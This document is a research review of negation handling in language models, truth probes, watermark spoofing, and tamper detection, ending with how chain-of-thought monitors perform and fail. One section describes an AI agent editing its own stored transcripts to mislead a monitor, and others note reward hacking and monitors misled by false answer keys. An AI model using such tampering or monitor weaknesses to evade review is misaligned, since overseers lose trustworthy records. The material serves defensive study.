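Both studies find that models suppress one idea and promote another, but they explain the failures differently. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* attributes them to a correction that is too weak, while Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a shortcut that overrides the correction. Both could be right, since whether a correction is too weak depends on what opposes it. Zhou and colleagues tested one family of short sentences with explicit words such as "not", so their account may not cover words like "unhappy" or "seldom".

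### Four sentences and a truth direction

A model's internal state may also show whether a sentence is true. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical one. It takes the list of numbers h at the last position of a sentence, subtracts the average list, and computes

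probability that the sentence is true = σ(w · h),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights w, which researchers call a truth direction, because sentences farther along it look more likely to be true. In 2023, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that large models represent the truth of simple statements in this linear way.

To see why negation causes problems, suppose a model's internal state records only whether the city and country in a sentence match, with a strength of 2, and whether the whole sentence is true, with a strength of 1.

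| Sentence | Match | Truth | Score from affirmative probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +2 | +1 | +10 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −2 | −1 | −10 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | −2 | +1 | −6 |
| Paris is not in France. | +2 | −1 | +6 |

In the two affirmative sentences, match and truth always agree, so a probe trained only on such sentences cannot separate them and uses both. A simple probe takes the average true sentence minus the average false one, which gives the direction (4, 2) and the score 4 × match + 2 × truth. It classifies both affirmative sentences correctly but gets both negated ones backwards, because match is the stronger signal. If the strengths were swapped, it would get all four right.

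Training on both affirmative and negated sentences solves the problem. For negated sentences, true minus false gives (−4, 2). Adding this to the affirmative direction, (4, 2), gives (0, 4), which depends only on truth. Subtracting the negated direction from the affirmative one gives (8, 0), which depends only on match. Researchers call this the polarity direction because its relationship to truth reverses when a sentence is negated.

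Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, a direction based on affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the direction consistently ranks false statements above true ones. The general truth direction scored 0.95 on the negated statements.

A classifier can score below chance on negated statements without using anything a language model has learned about truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of affirmative statements about cities, with no access to a language model's internal state. One that had memorized pairs of cities and countries classified only 35 percent of the negated versions correctly, because adding "not" reverses the correct label for every pair. Memorized pairs can't explain Vicidomini's result, since that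 test left out the facts used to find the direction.

### Early and middle layers

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both kinds of statement.

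The balance between the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. So the model seems to represent the claim without its "not" in the early layers and combine the two later. An earlier study described truth as two-dimensional, but it examined only layer 12, where both directions happen to be about equally strong.

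The general direction works best for facts the model can recall. Poulis and colleagues tried statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Probes did well on arithmetic with one operation, but those trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. With three operations, there may be little truth signal to find, because a small model may not have worked out the result by the end of the equation.

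The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new direction was almost unrelated to the old one in some layers. A monitoring probe would therefore need testing with the prompts the model actually receives.

### Do probes work on negated sentences?

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2024 that existing probes fail on negated statements and so are not reliable lie detectors. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply that this failure is mainly due to the language model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the most capable model tested.

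Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, a threshold too low for practical use. They also tested only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B this was around layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so a slightly later layer might have given better results. Still, their results and the layer experiments are consistent if more capable models combine a claim with its negation earlier or more completely.

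*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports that further training also affects how models handle "not". It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions given post-training to make them useful assistants. The models had to say whether negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. The test used 748 pairs of true and false statements. The table shows results for two models before and after the first stage of post-training, converted to AUC from a related measure in the paper.

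| | OLMo 2 7B, before | OLMo 2 7B, after | Apertus 1.5 8B, before | Apertus 1.5 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

A probe trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly in both base models, so both contained the information. In their answers, however, Apertus ranked the statements backwards and OLMo used the information only weakly. Both models also answered "False" almost every time. Laubrock applied the probe trained on affirmative statements two thirds of the way through the network, and it still got true and false backwards, so choosing a later layer does not always help.

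Laubrock traced most of the improvement to the middle layers. He replaced a base model's internal state halfway through the network with that of the post-trained version, but only for the words after the statement, such as "Answer:". This completely repaired the base model's answers. Post-training had mainly changed how the model turned what it represented into an answer.

After all stages of post-training, each of the six models in the study had an AUC of about 0.99 or higher on the negated statements. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer to only 47 percent of the negated questions described earlier. So the same model can rank negated statements almost perfectly by truth and still name Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain. This supports the objection that the question is a poor test of reading, at least for short statements of well-known facts. A "not" in the middle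 of a long report is harder to test by ranking statements, and the model may not know the relevant facts.

A probe that is good at detecting whether statements are true is not necessarily a good lie detector. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many such probes failed when a model played a character with false beliefs.

### Why embeddings put opposites together

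Embedding models, which many programs use to compare texts, can rate a sentence as more similar to its opposite than to a paraphrase. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MPNet, a popular embedding model. MPNet rates "Global warming is real" as slightly more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). This happens because embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts.

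The effect can be even harder to spot in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

This matters when a program uses similarity to check meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a safety check meant to detect when an AI system's rewritten instructions had changed in meaning. It raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. The check approved all 15 harmless rewrites, but it also approved all 56 harmful changes, whose lowest similarity was 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96.

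People usually change more words when they paraphrase a sentence than when they reverse its meaning, which makes embedding models look worse at recognizing meaning than they are. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept about the same share of the original words, the two best of nine setups distinguished them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. These numbers are rough because each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind. But real paraphrases aren't matched to reversals in this way, and replacing the check's embedding model with one of the best two did not help on new examples.

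*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that match text with images. Adding "not" shifts the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, so the embedding contains information about the negation, but a simple similarity score uses it poorly.

Retraining can help. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. They then trained MPNet to move each sentence closer to its hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school", and farther from its negated ones. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, while its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85.

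They also tested the model on NevIR, a search test with pairs of queries that differ in negation, such as what to do and what to avoid when a friend has a seizure. The model must rank two documents correctly for both queries, and random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Retraining raised the score from 8 to 41 percent. The average on 56 general tests fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but the score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43 to 36, a substantial loss for a model that people often use for search.

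The training also makes other edits harder to catch, because it teaches the model that "will go" and "will probably go" are similar, although swapping one for the other can make a true statement false. In Frias's test, the safety check did worse on changed quantities, and on instructions in which "must" had become "should", than on negation.

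## Telling whether a text was altered after it was written

A text has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. Checking this is different from checking whether its claims are true, which someone can do with the right source. Confirming a text's integrity takes no knowledge of the subject, and it rules out the possibility that someone later added a "not".

Integrity is separate from truth and from provenance (who or what produced the text). Each text in this table has only one of the three:

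| Text | Known origin | Unchanged | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's report that Norwood has sued Calvex, after someone added "not" | Yes | No | No |
| An anonymous letter saying that Norwood has not sued, still in its sealed envelope | No | Yes | No |
| An anonymous post saying that Norwood has not sued, after someone deleted the "not" | No | No | Yes |

The edited report is the most likely of these to mislead people, because the model's developer may be able to confirm where it came from.

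### How a watermark works

Writing style is an unreliable sign of origin, so some developers deliberately add a watermark. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely studied kind. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. The lists change at every step and look random to anyone without the key. Someone who has it needs only the text to recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

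If a text has T tokens, n of them green, and the green list always covers a share γ of the vocabulary, the detector computes

z = (n − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Text without the watermark should score near 0. Gloaguen and colleagues count a text as watermarked if it scores above 4, which about one in 30,000 unwatermarked texts would do by chance.

Suppose a model writes a 200-word report, each word is one token, and half the vocabulary is green at each step. Without a watermark, about 100 words would be green. Suppose that with one, 150 are, which gives a score of 50/√50, or 7.1. Now someone changes "may close" to "must close". This may replace a green word with a red one. If each green list depends on the previous word, the word after "must" also gets a new list and may turn red. In the worst case, 148 green words remain and the score falls to 6.8.

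The average effect is even smaller. Three quarters of the original words are green, compared with half of the words whose lists or wording have changed, so each edit lowers the number of green words by about half a word. An attacker who makes scattered one-word changes would typically need to replace about 44 of the 200 words to bring the score below 4.

### Piggyback spoofing

Designers want watermarks to survive editing, since otherwise anyone could remove one by changing a few words. But such a watermark also survives an edit that reverses the text's meaning. Researchers call attacks that exploit this weakness "piggyback spoofing." An attacker can change a few well-chosen words in a watermarked text without having the key or access to the model.

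*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model praises a student as "a problem-solver" with "outstanding character". A spoofing attack changes this to "a troublemaker" with "questionable character". The share of green words falls only from 95 to 85 percent, so the detector still attributes the text to the model.

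The detector correctly reports that the model wrote most of the words. People are mistaken when they take this result as confirmation that the model wrote a particular claim. A single score that allows for small corrections can't confirm that, because fixing a typo and adding "not" change about the same number of tokens. Classifiers trained to ignore all small changes have the same problem.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, measured how well older watermarks reveal tampering. They flagged a text if its watermark score was lower than the scores of 99 percent of untouched texts. None of four older methods caught more than 23 percent of the altered texts in any test. One of them, SIR, bases its green lists on embeddings so that the watermark will survive rewording. SIR caught none of the altered texts in six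 of eight tests, which is unsurprising because sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

Piggyback spoofing differs from forgery, in which an attacker collects many watermarked texts, learns which words tend to be green, and writes new text that passes the watermark test. Gloaguen and colleagues found that forgers leave traces because they choose green words more reliably in contexts they have seen before. Their test would be little help against piggyback spoofing, where the watermarked model itself chose nearly all the green words.

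### Tying the watermark to the meaning

Liu and colleagues try to make the watermark disappear when the meaning changes. They have a language model paraphrase a finished text while adding the watermark. A second model reads the whole original text and produces a single green list based on its meaning. To test a text later, the detector builds a new list from it. If the meaning is the same, the list should be similar enough for the detector to find the watermark, but reversing the meaning should change the list so that the detector no longer finds it.

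The second model learns this from groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a version with a distorted meaning. Let s⁺ be the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for the original and the paraphrase, and s⁻ the similarity between its outputs for the original and the distorted version. Training minimizes

max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + α),

which reaches zero once the paraphrase is closer to the original than the distorted version is by at least the margin α.

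The watermark's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on unaltered texts. It fell to between 0.19 and 0.38 after an attacker reversed a text's tone or inserted hate speech, while four older methods stayed at 0.90 or above. The watermark is meant to disappear after such edits, so a lower score is better. But harmless paraphrasing also lowered the AUC, to between 0.67 and 0.81. The paper reports no false-alarm rates.

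These results may not extend to false facts. The second model began as a classifier of positive and negative tone, and its training used the same kinds of attack as the test. Nothing in that training would teach it that the difference between "$12 million" and "$15 million" matters.

Even when the method works, it hides the evidence of tampering, because an altered text looks as if it never had a watermark, like something a person wrote. This protects the developer from blame for the altered version, but readers get no warning that an earlier version existed.

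### Two signals in one text

*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and uses two signals to identify the altered texts. A trained model produces two sets of token preferences for any passage, which agree if the passage is benign and disagree if it is malicious. The detector uses the average disagreement to decide whether a text has been altered. The average AUC was 0.93, but that figure overstates how well the method works. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it caught between 26 and 78 percent of the altered texts, depending on the model and the collection. Allowing 10 percent false alarms raised this to between 66 and 87 percent.

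This disagreement depends only on what the passage says, not on whether its words follow either set of preferences. A malicious text with no watermark would get the same score, so this part of DualGuard detects harmful content. A separate score does use the watermark. The model follows the second set of preferences when it writes harmful text, but harmful text that an attacker adds later should not follow them. This score distinguished the two sources with an average AUC of 0.87. Neither score is likely to help with "Norwood has not sued Calvex", which is false but not harmful in the sense that DualGuard learns.

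Feng and colleagues' system, Cocktail, checks for edits without judging content. It puts two watermarks into every token, one designed to survive edits and one designed to be broken by them. The robust watermark's green lists depend only on the previous token, while the fragile watermark's lists depend on all the preceding text. Changing one word therefore gives every later token a new fragile list, and those tokens are green on the new lists only about half the time, as expected by chance.

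For each token, the program adjusts the probabilities in 30 rounds, divided between the two watermarks. If the green tokens in a round have a total probability of q, the program multiplies each green token's probability by 2 − q and each red token's by 1 − q. With q at 0.6, for example, green tokens become 40 percent more likely and red ones 60 percent less likely, and the probabilities still add up to 1. Because the lists are random, these changes cancel out on average, so the watermark need not lower the quality of the text.

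If a text has a high robust score and a low fragile score, the model wrote it and someone later changed it. The table shows the scores for one 200-token text about summer and tiki bars. The attacker made nine word changes, including turning "tiki is not dead" into "tiki is dead".

| Version | Robust score | Fragile score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.29 | 9.63 | Intact |
| Nine words changed | 10.63 | −0.78 | Tampered |
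| 81 letters replaced by identical-looking ones | 11.29 | 9.63 | Intact |

Cocktail caught between 89.5 and 100 percent of altered texts with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The attacks were fairly heavy, and none of the tests was limited to a single changed word. The attacks either replaced 5 or 10 percent of the tokens at random or reversed the tone of a text by changing no more than a set share of its words, which ranged from 5 to 30 percent.

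A single edit is harder to detect the later it comes in the text. An edit halfway through should leave about half of the fragile score, because it doesn't affect the tokens before it. An edit to the last word leaves almost all of the score. Liu and colleagues' example of a one-word attack changes "good" to "bad" at the end of a sentence, and Cocktail would probably miss that edit if the text ended there. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest scoring the final part of a text separately.

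### What harmless corrections do

Before computing the fragile watermark, Cocktail removes differences in capitalization, spacing, invisible characters and lookalike letters. It treats any other edit as tampering, so fixing a spelling mistake can produce the same verdict as deleting a "not". The 1 percent false-alarm rate applies only to unedited texts.

Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 watermarked texts. Attackers have changed 10, editors have made harmless corrections to 300, and the other 690 are untouched. If the fragile watermark catches every edit, it flags 310 edited texts and about 7 untouched ones. It is an excellent test of whether a text was altered, since 98 percent of the flagged texts have changed, but its precision for malicious edits is only 3 percent.

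A signature that fails on unedited text is worse. Bileve, an older scheme, embeds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can create and that matches only the exact content signed. When Feng and colleagues tested it, the signature failed on 91 percent of texts that nobody had edited. This happened because Bileve signs the model's tokens, and software that splits the finished text into tokens again may split it differently. Every signature passed when checked against the original tokens, but a signature is useful to readers only if it covers the text they receive.

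### Finding the changed word

In *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025) use a watermark to locate edits. In the simplest version, they divide the vocabulary into two sets, A and B, and push the model to alternate between them. If the pattern is perfect, adding or deleting one token in the middle of the text always puts two tokens from the same set side by side, so an added or deleted "not" breaks the pattern. Replacing a token breaks the pattern only if the new token comes from the other set, and deleting two neighboring tokens doesn't break it. A longer pattern with four sets catches more deletions but lowers the quality of the text.

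The researchers also tested misinformation edits that are unusually close to the ones this report covers. They generated 139 texts of 100 tokens each, using the simple alternating pattern, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash add misinformation to each by changing at most six words. People reviewed a sample of 50 and found clear misinformation in 90 percent.

| Tokens changed | Texts | Edits detected |
|---|---|---|
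| 1 | 59 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 44 | 90.9% |
| 3–9 | 36 | 91.7% |

These are good results for such small edits, but they come with many false alarms. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 10 percent of the positions within a text, not 10 percent of texts. Each false flag counts as a false alarm at every position within three tokens of it, so a 10 percent rate means roughly one false flag per 100-token text. Unless the false flags cluster in a few texts, most unedited texts would have at least one. False flags occur because the model sometimes breaks the pattern itself, for instance when the only word that fits comes from the wrong set.

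The method therefore seems more useful for finding the likely edit in a text someone already suspects than for deciding which texts to suspect. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that edits of one or two tokens are still hard to detect.

### Two lines in the Linux kernel

Anyone who has a trusted copy of a text can find an edit by comparing the two, with no need for a watermark. An attempt to tamper with Linux in 2003 shows how well this can work. Developers kept the main copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in a system called BitKeeper. BitMover, the company that made BitKeeper, also maintained a copy on a public server for people who used a different system, CVS. In November 2003, someone added two lines to the CVS copy:

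```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

In C, "==" checks whether two values are equal, while "=" sets the first to the second. With "==", the code would return an error if the administrator, user 0, used an odd combination of options. With "=", it gives administrator powers to any program that uses those options. The extra parentheses around the second condition stop the compiler from warning about the "=".

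In *BK2CVS problem*, a discussion on the kernel developers' mailing list, BitMover's Larry McVoy (2003) explained how the company found the change. Every night, an automated job computed checksums for the files on the public server and for a copy on BitMover's own machines. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a one-character edit will almost certainly change it. The job emailed the staff if the checksums differed, "which is what caught this difference". McVoy said BitMover found and fixed the problem in less than 24 hours.

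Reading the code might not have been enough to catch the edit. After the checksum comparison exposed it, McVoy posted the two lines to the list, but he did not notice the single "=" until another developer asked whether the change was a backdoor.

Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, a 2013 blog post, gives a slightly different account, in which McVoy noticed a change with no pointer to a record of approval. In the first message, McVoy did mention that the log entries lacked the usual pointers, but as evidence that someone had edited the public copy directly. McVoy also reported there that the file had failed a check after its transfer. *Attempted attack on Linux kernel foiled* (Lemos, 2003) credited BitKeeper's security features, which is closer to McVoy's explanation but less specific.

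The change would probably not have reached an official release. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in the discussion that new code reached him by email or through BitKeeper, and that people who merged code through BitKeeper would not have used the CVS copy. McVoy was less sure. He thought a CVS user might have unknowingly included the backdoor in a contribution.

### What a trusted copy can and can't do

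Comparing a text with the original catches a one-character edit as easily as a complete rewrite, and it almost never flags an unchanged text. Like a fragile watermark, it flags harmless corrections too, but it also shows exactly which words changed, so a person or a model can judge whether the difference matters.

The copy has to be kept where the attacker can't change it. If BitMover had kept its only checksums on the public server, the intruder could have replaced them along with the file. Watermarks are for readers who have no such copy, as when a text has been passed around online.

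A comparison also can't show that the trusted copy was good. In the same discussion, the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o described a more worrying attack. Someone could email Torvalds a supposed bug fix that opened a security hole, and make it look like the work of a trusted developer. If Torvalds accepted it, the main copy would contain the hole and every other copy would match. Ts'o wanted each change to have a digital signature so that anyone could check who had submitted it. That would make impersonation harder, but a trusted developer could still sign bad code.

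### Stored transcripts of AI systems

The same choice arises when a developer stores transcripts of an AI system's reasoning and actions for a monitor to read later. If someone changes "so that the auditor cannot find them" to "so that the auditor can find them", the monitor will have no reason to flag the transcript. An AI agent with permission to edit files might be able to make this change to its own transcripts.

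A watermark would be a poor defense because small edits that reverse a text's meaning are the kind that watermarks handle worst. It is also unnecessary, because the software that runs the model can save a copy or a checksum of the text as soon as the model produces it, on a machine that the model can't modify. The monitor's software can then check each transcript against that record before the monitor reads it.

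If each entry has a separate checksum, the checksums won't reveal that an entire entry was deleted. One solution is to include the previous entry's checksum when calculating the next one, so that deleting an entry causes a mismatch. The latest checksum must be stored where an attacker can't change it, or the attacker could recalculate all the checksums to hide the deletion. Developers who remove personal information from transcripts also need to keep the originals, because the edited versions will no longer match their checksums.

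These precautions protect only what the model originally wrote. If a model moves the logs to hide them but writes "so that the auditor can find them", the sentence will pass every integrity check.

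## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A checksum can confirm that a stored transcript is exactly what the model wrote, but a monitor, usually another language model, still has to read and judge it. Developers may want the monitor to judge several things, and a small edit does not affect them all the same way.

### Four questions about one trace

Researchers often call a model's written reasoning its trace. A monitor reading a trace may have to answer any of these questions:

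| Subject | Question | What a small edit to a finished trace can do |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is this step true? | Make a true step false |
| Validity | Does the conclusion follow from the steps? | Break the argument, sometimes without making any number wrong |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation that produced the answer? | Make the record inaccurate, but not change the computation |
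| Intent | Does the model intend harm? | Reverse the stated purpose, but not the real one |

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of invalid reasoning that reaches a correct answer. In an invented math problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To count a manatee's organs, the model should add glands and ilea. If it adds manatees and ilea instead, the step is invalid but the total is the same. The trace gives each quantity a one-letter name, so the valid and invalid versions differ by one letter.

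Faithfulness and intent depend on facts about the model, and editing a finished trace does not change those facts. Changing "so that the auditor cannot find them" to "can find them" would mislead the monitor about the model's purpose without changing that purpose. If the edit is made while the model is still reasoning, however, the model may act on the altered sentence, because it uses its earlier text as input for what it writes next.

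Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn against treating evidence for one property of a model's reasoning as evidence for another. They distinguish four properties, which the model that moves the logs can illustrate:

- **Visibility:** an observer can read some version of the model's reasoning about the logs.
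- **Faithfulness:** the reasons in the trace are the ones that actually led the model to move them.
- **Localizability:** researchers can find a compact part of the network where an intervention predictably changes what the model does with them.
- **Monitorability:** a particular kind of monitor detects harmful moves more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases it has not seen before.

A monitor may fail to understand a faithful trace, and it may reach the right verdict from an unfaithful one.

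Researchers also measure faithfulness and monitorability differently. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model receives the first model's trace and answer for one question, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question. The more the trace improves these predictions, the more faithful it is. The study measures monitorability as the share of problem cases that a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that flags 80 percent of problem cases and passes 90 percent of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

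### The case for reading the reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that some tasks force a model to write down its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design in which information moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Models also tend to use words with their ordinary meanings, because they learn to write from human text.

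Models also tend to write down reasoning even when they don't strictly need to. Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting a flaw in a test often write things like "Let's hack", which a monitor can catch without reading closely. A plan that runs over many sentences is also probably harder to disguise by changing one word, since the other sentences would contradict the change.

Neither argument requires the trace to be complete or perfectly faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites a finding by Emmons and colleagues from the same year that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. They also argued that a monitor needs useful evidence more than a faithful account. But a model might do something dangerous that takes little reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025)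 therefore calls for developers to test what their models can do without a chain of thought.

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), Guan and colleagues directly measure how well monitors work. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes their three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change the prompt or the environment, and the monitor has to find evidence that the change influenced the model. In the second, the monitor has to find a valid path to a correct answer. In the third, it has to detect a property of the model's behavior, such as cheating on an impossible coding task. Guan and colleagues also compare monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything.

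Scoring the first kind of test takes some care, because a model given a hint might have solved the problem anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this score:

score = min(share of hinted successes that the monitor attributes to the hint / smallest share that the hint must have caused, 1).

If a hint raises a model's success rate from 40 to 60 percent, it must have caused at least a third of the successes. A monitor that attributes 20 percent of the successes to the hint scores 0.6, which is 20 percent divided by one third. A monitor that attributes every success to the hint would get a perfect score, so the score should be reported with a measure of false alarms.

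*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning trace may leave out the relevant information, it may include it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. The paper also finds that training can improve monitorability.

Missing information is a more serious concern with the newest models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Monitoring is still valuable where it works. OpenAI said its monitor would probably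 have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving the company Hugging Face, but the monitor was not running at the time.

A one-word edit mainly tests whether a monitor can judge clear text. Several recent experiments measure this with ordinary reasoning errors.

### Physics solutions with natural errors

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The models wrote their solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers planted no errors. Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models labeled all of them through a debate. The lead author then settled the disagreements.

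| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No false step | 130 |
| Correct | At least one false step | 24 |
| Wrong | At least one false step | 83 |

Eight language models served as monitors and had to identify the first error in each solution or report that there was none. They did this once with only the question and the solution, and again with a reference answer labeled in the prompt as known to be correct. The prompt included a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

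With the reference answer, the monitors' mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.80. The share of flawed solutions in which they found the exact first false step rose less, from 26 to 38 percent.

The improvement in detection came from solutions with wrong answers, where the monitors' recall rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, recall fell from about 52 to 44 percent. With so few solutions, that drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

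Anyone with a reference answer can spot a wrong conclusion without reading the argument. A program that only compared final answers with the reference would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers and none of the 130 clean solutions. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.89, higher than the monitors' average, but it would miss all 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step.

On the 154 solutions with correct answers, the monitors' balanced accuracy was 0.59 without the reference answer and 0.60 with it, compared with 0.50 for guessing. These poor scores are the fairest measure of how well the monitors checked the reasoning itself.

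The averages hide large differences between monitors. Without the reference answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73 percent of all flawed solutions and passed 96 percent of clean ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged nearly everything, so it caught 97 percent of flawed solutions but passed only 8 percent of clean ones.

Most of the errors in the 24 solutions were also harmless. Eight were in side explorations or the model later repaired them, seven were in supplementary claims, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a sound argument for their answer. One was about the vibrations of a violin. The task was to decide whether a frequency went up or down, and the model's solution gave a drop in amplitude as the reason it went down. The frequency does go down, but for a different reason.

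A monitor might have detected some of the harmless errors but classified them as unimportant, although its instructions were to report any false step. The labels are also uncertain, because the physicists and the debating models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79 percent of the time.

### Changing only the answer key

The solutions with right answers might differ in other ways from those with wrong answers, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment with seven of the monitors, keeping the solutions the same and changing only the answer that the prompt called correct.

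For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the monitors received the solution's own wrong answer as the certified answer. They flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they received the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they received no answer. The steps in the solutions hadn't changed, so if the monitors had mainly been checking the steps, changing the certified answer would have made little difference.

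The false certificate even led monitors to pass solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer had correctly identified the first false step. The same monitors passed 2 of these solutions when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

The researchers also tried the reverse, certifying a wrong answer as correct for 50 clean solutions. The flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 165 of 199 new false alarms, the monitor identified a step in the middle of the argument as the error, rather than the conclusion. So a monitor that names a specific faulty step may still have started from the answer and then searched for an error.

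If a reliable source says a solution's answer is right, the solution probably has fewer errors, but a monitor that relies on the certificate this heavily adds little to a program that compares answers. More capable monitors were not more resistant to false certificates. Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference answer, but only 19 percent when it had the matching false certificate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 84 to 27 percent.

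Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. One wrong number in an answer key can hide a flawed argument even if nobody edits the argument, so the key needs the same protection from tampering as the transcript.

### Persuasive reasoning for wrong answers

A trace can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had language models judge answers to 500 factual questions, with and without the reasoning behind each answer. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23 percent were correct.

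| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Right verdicts, answer only | Right verdicts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 88% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 93% | 39% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 41% | 74% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% | 35% | 63% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 19% | 76% | 84% |

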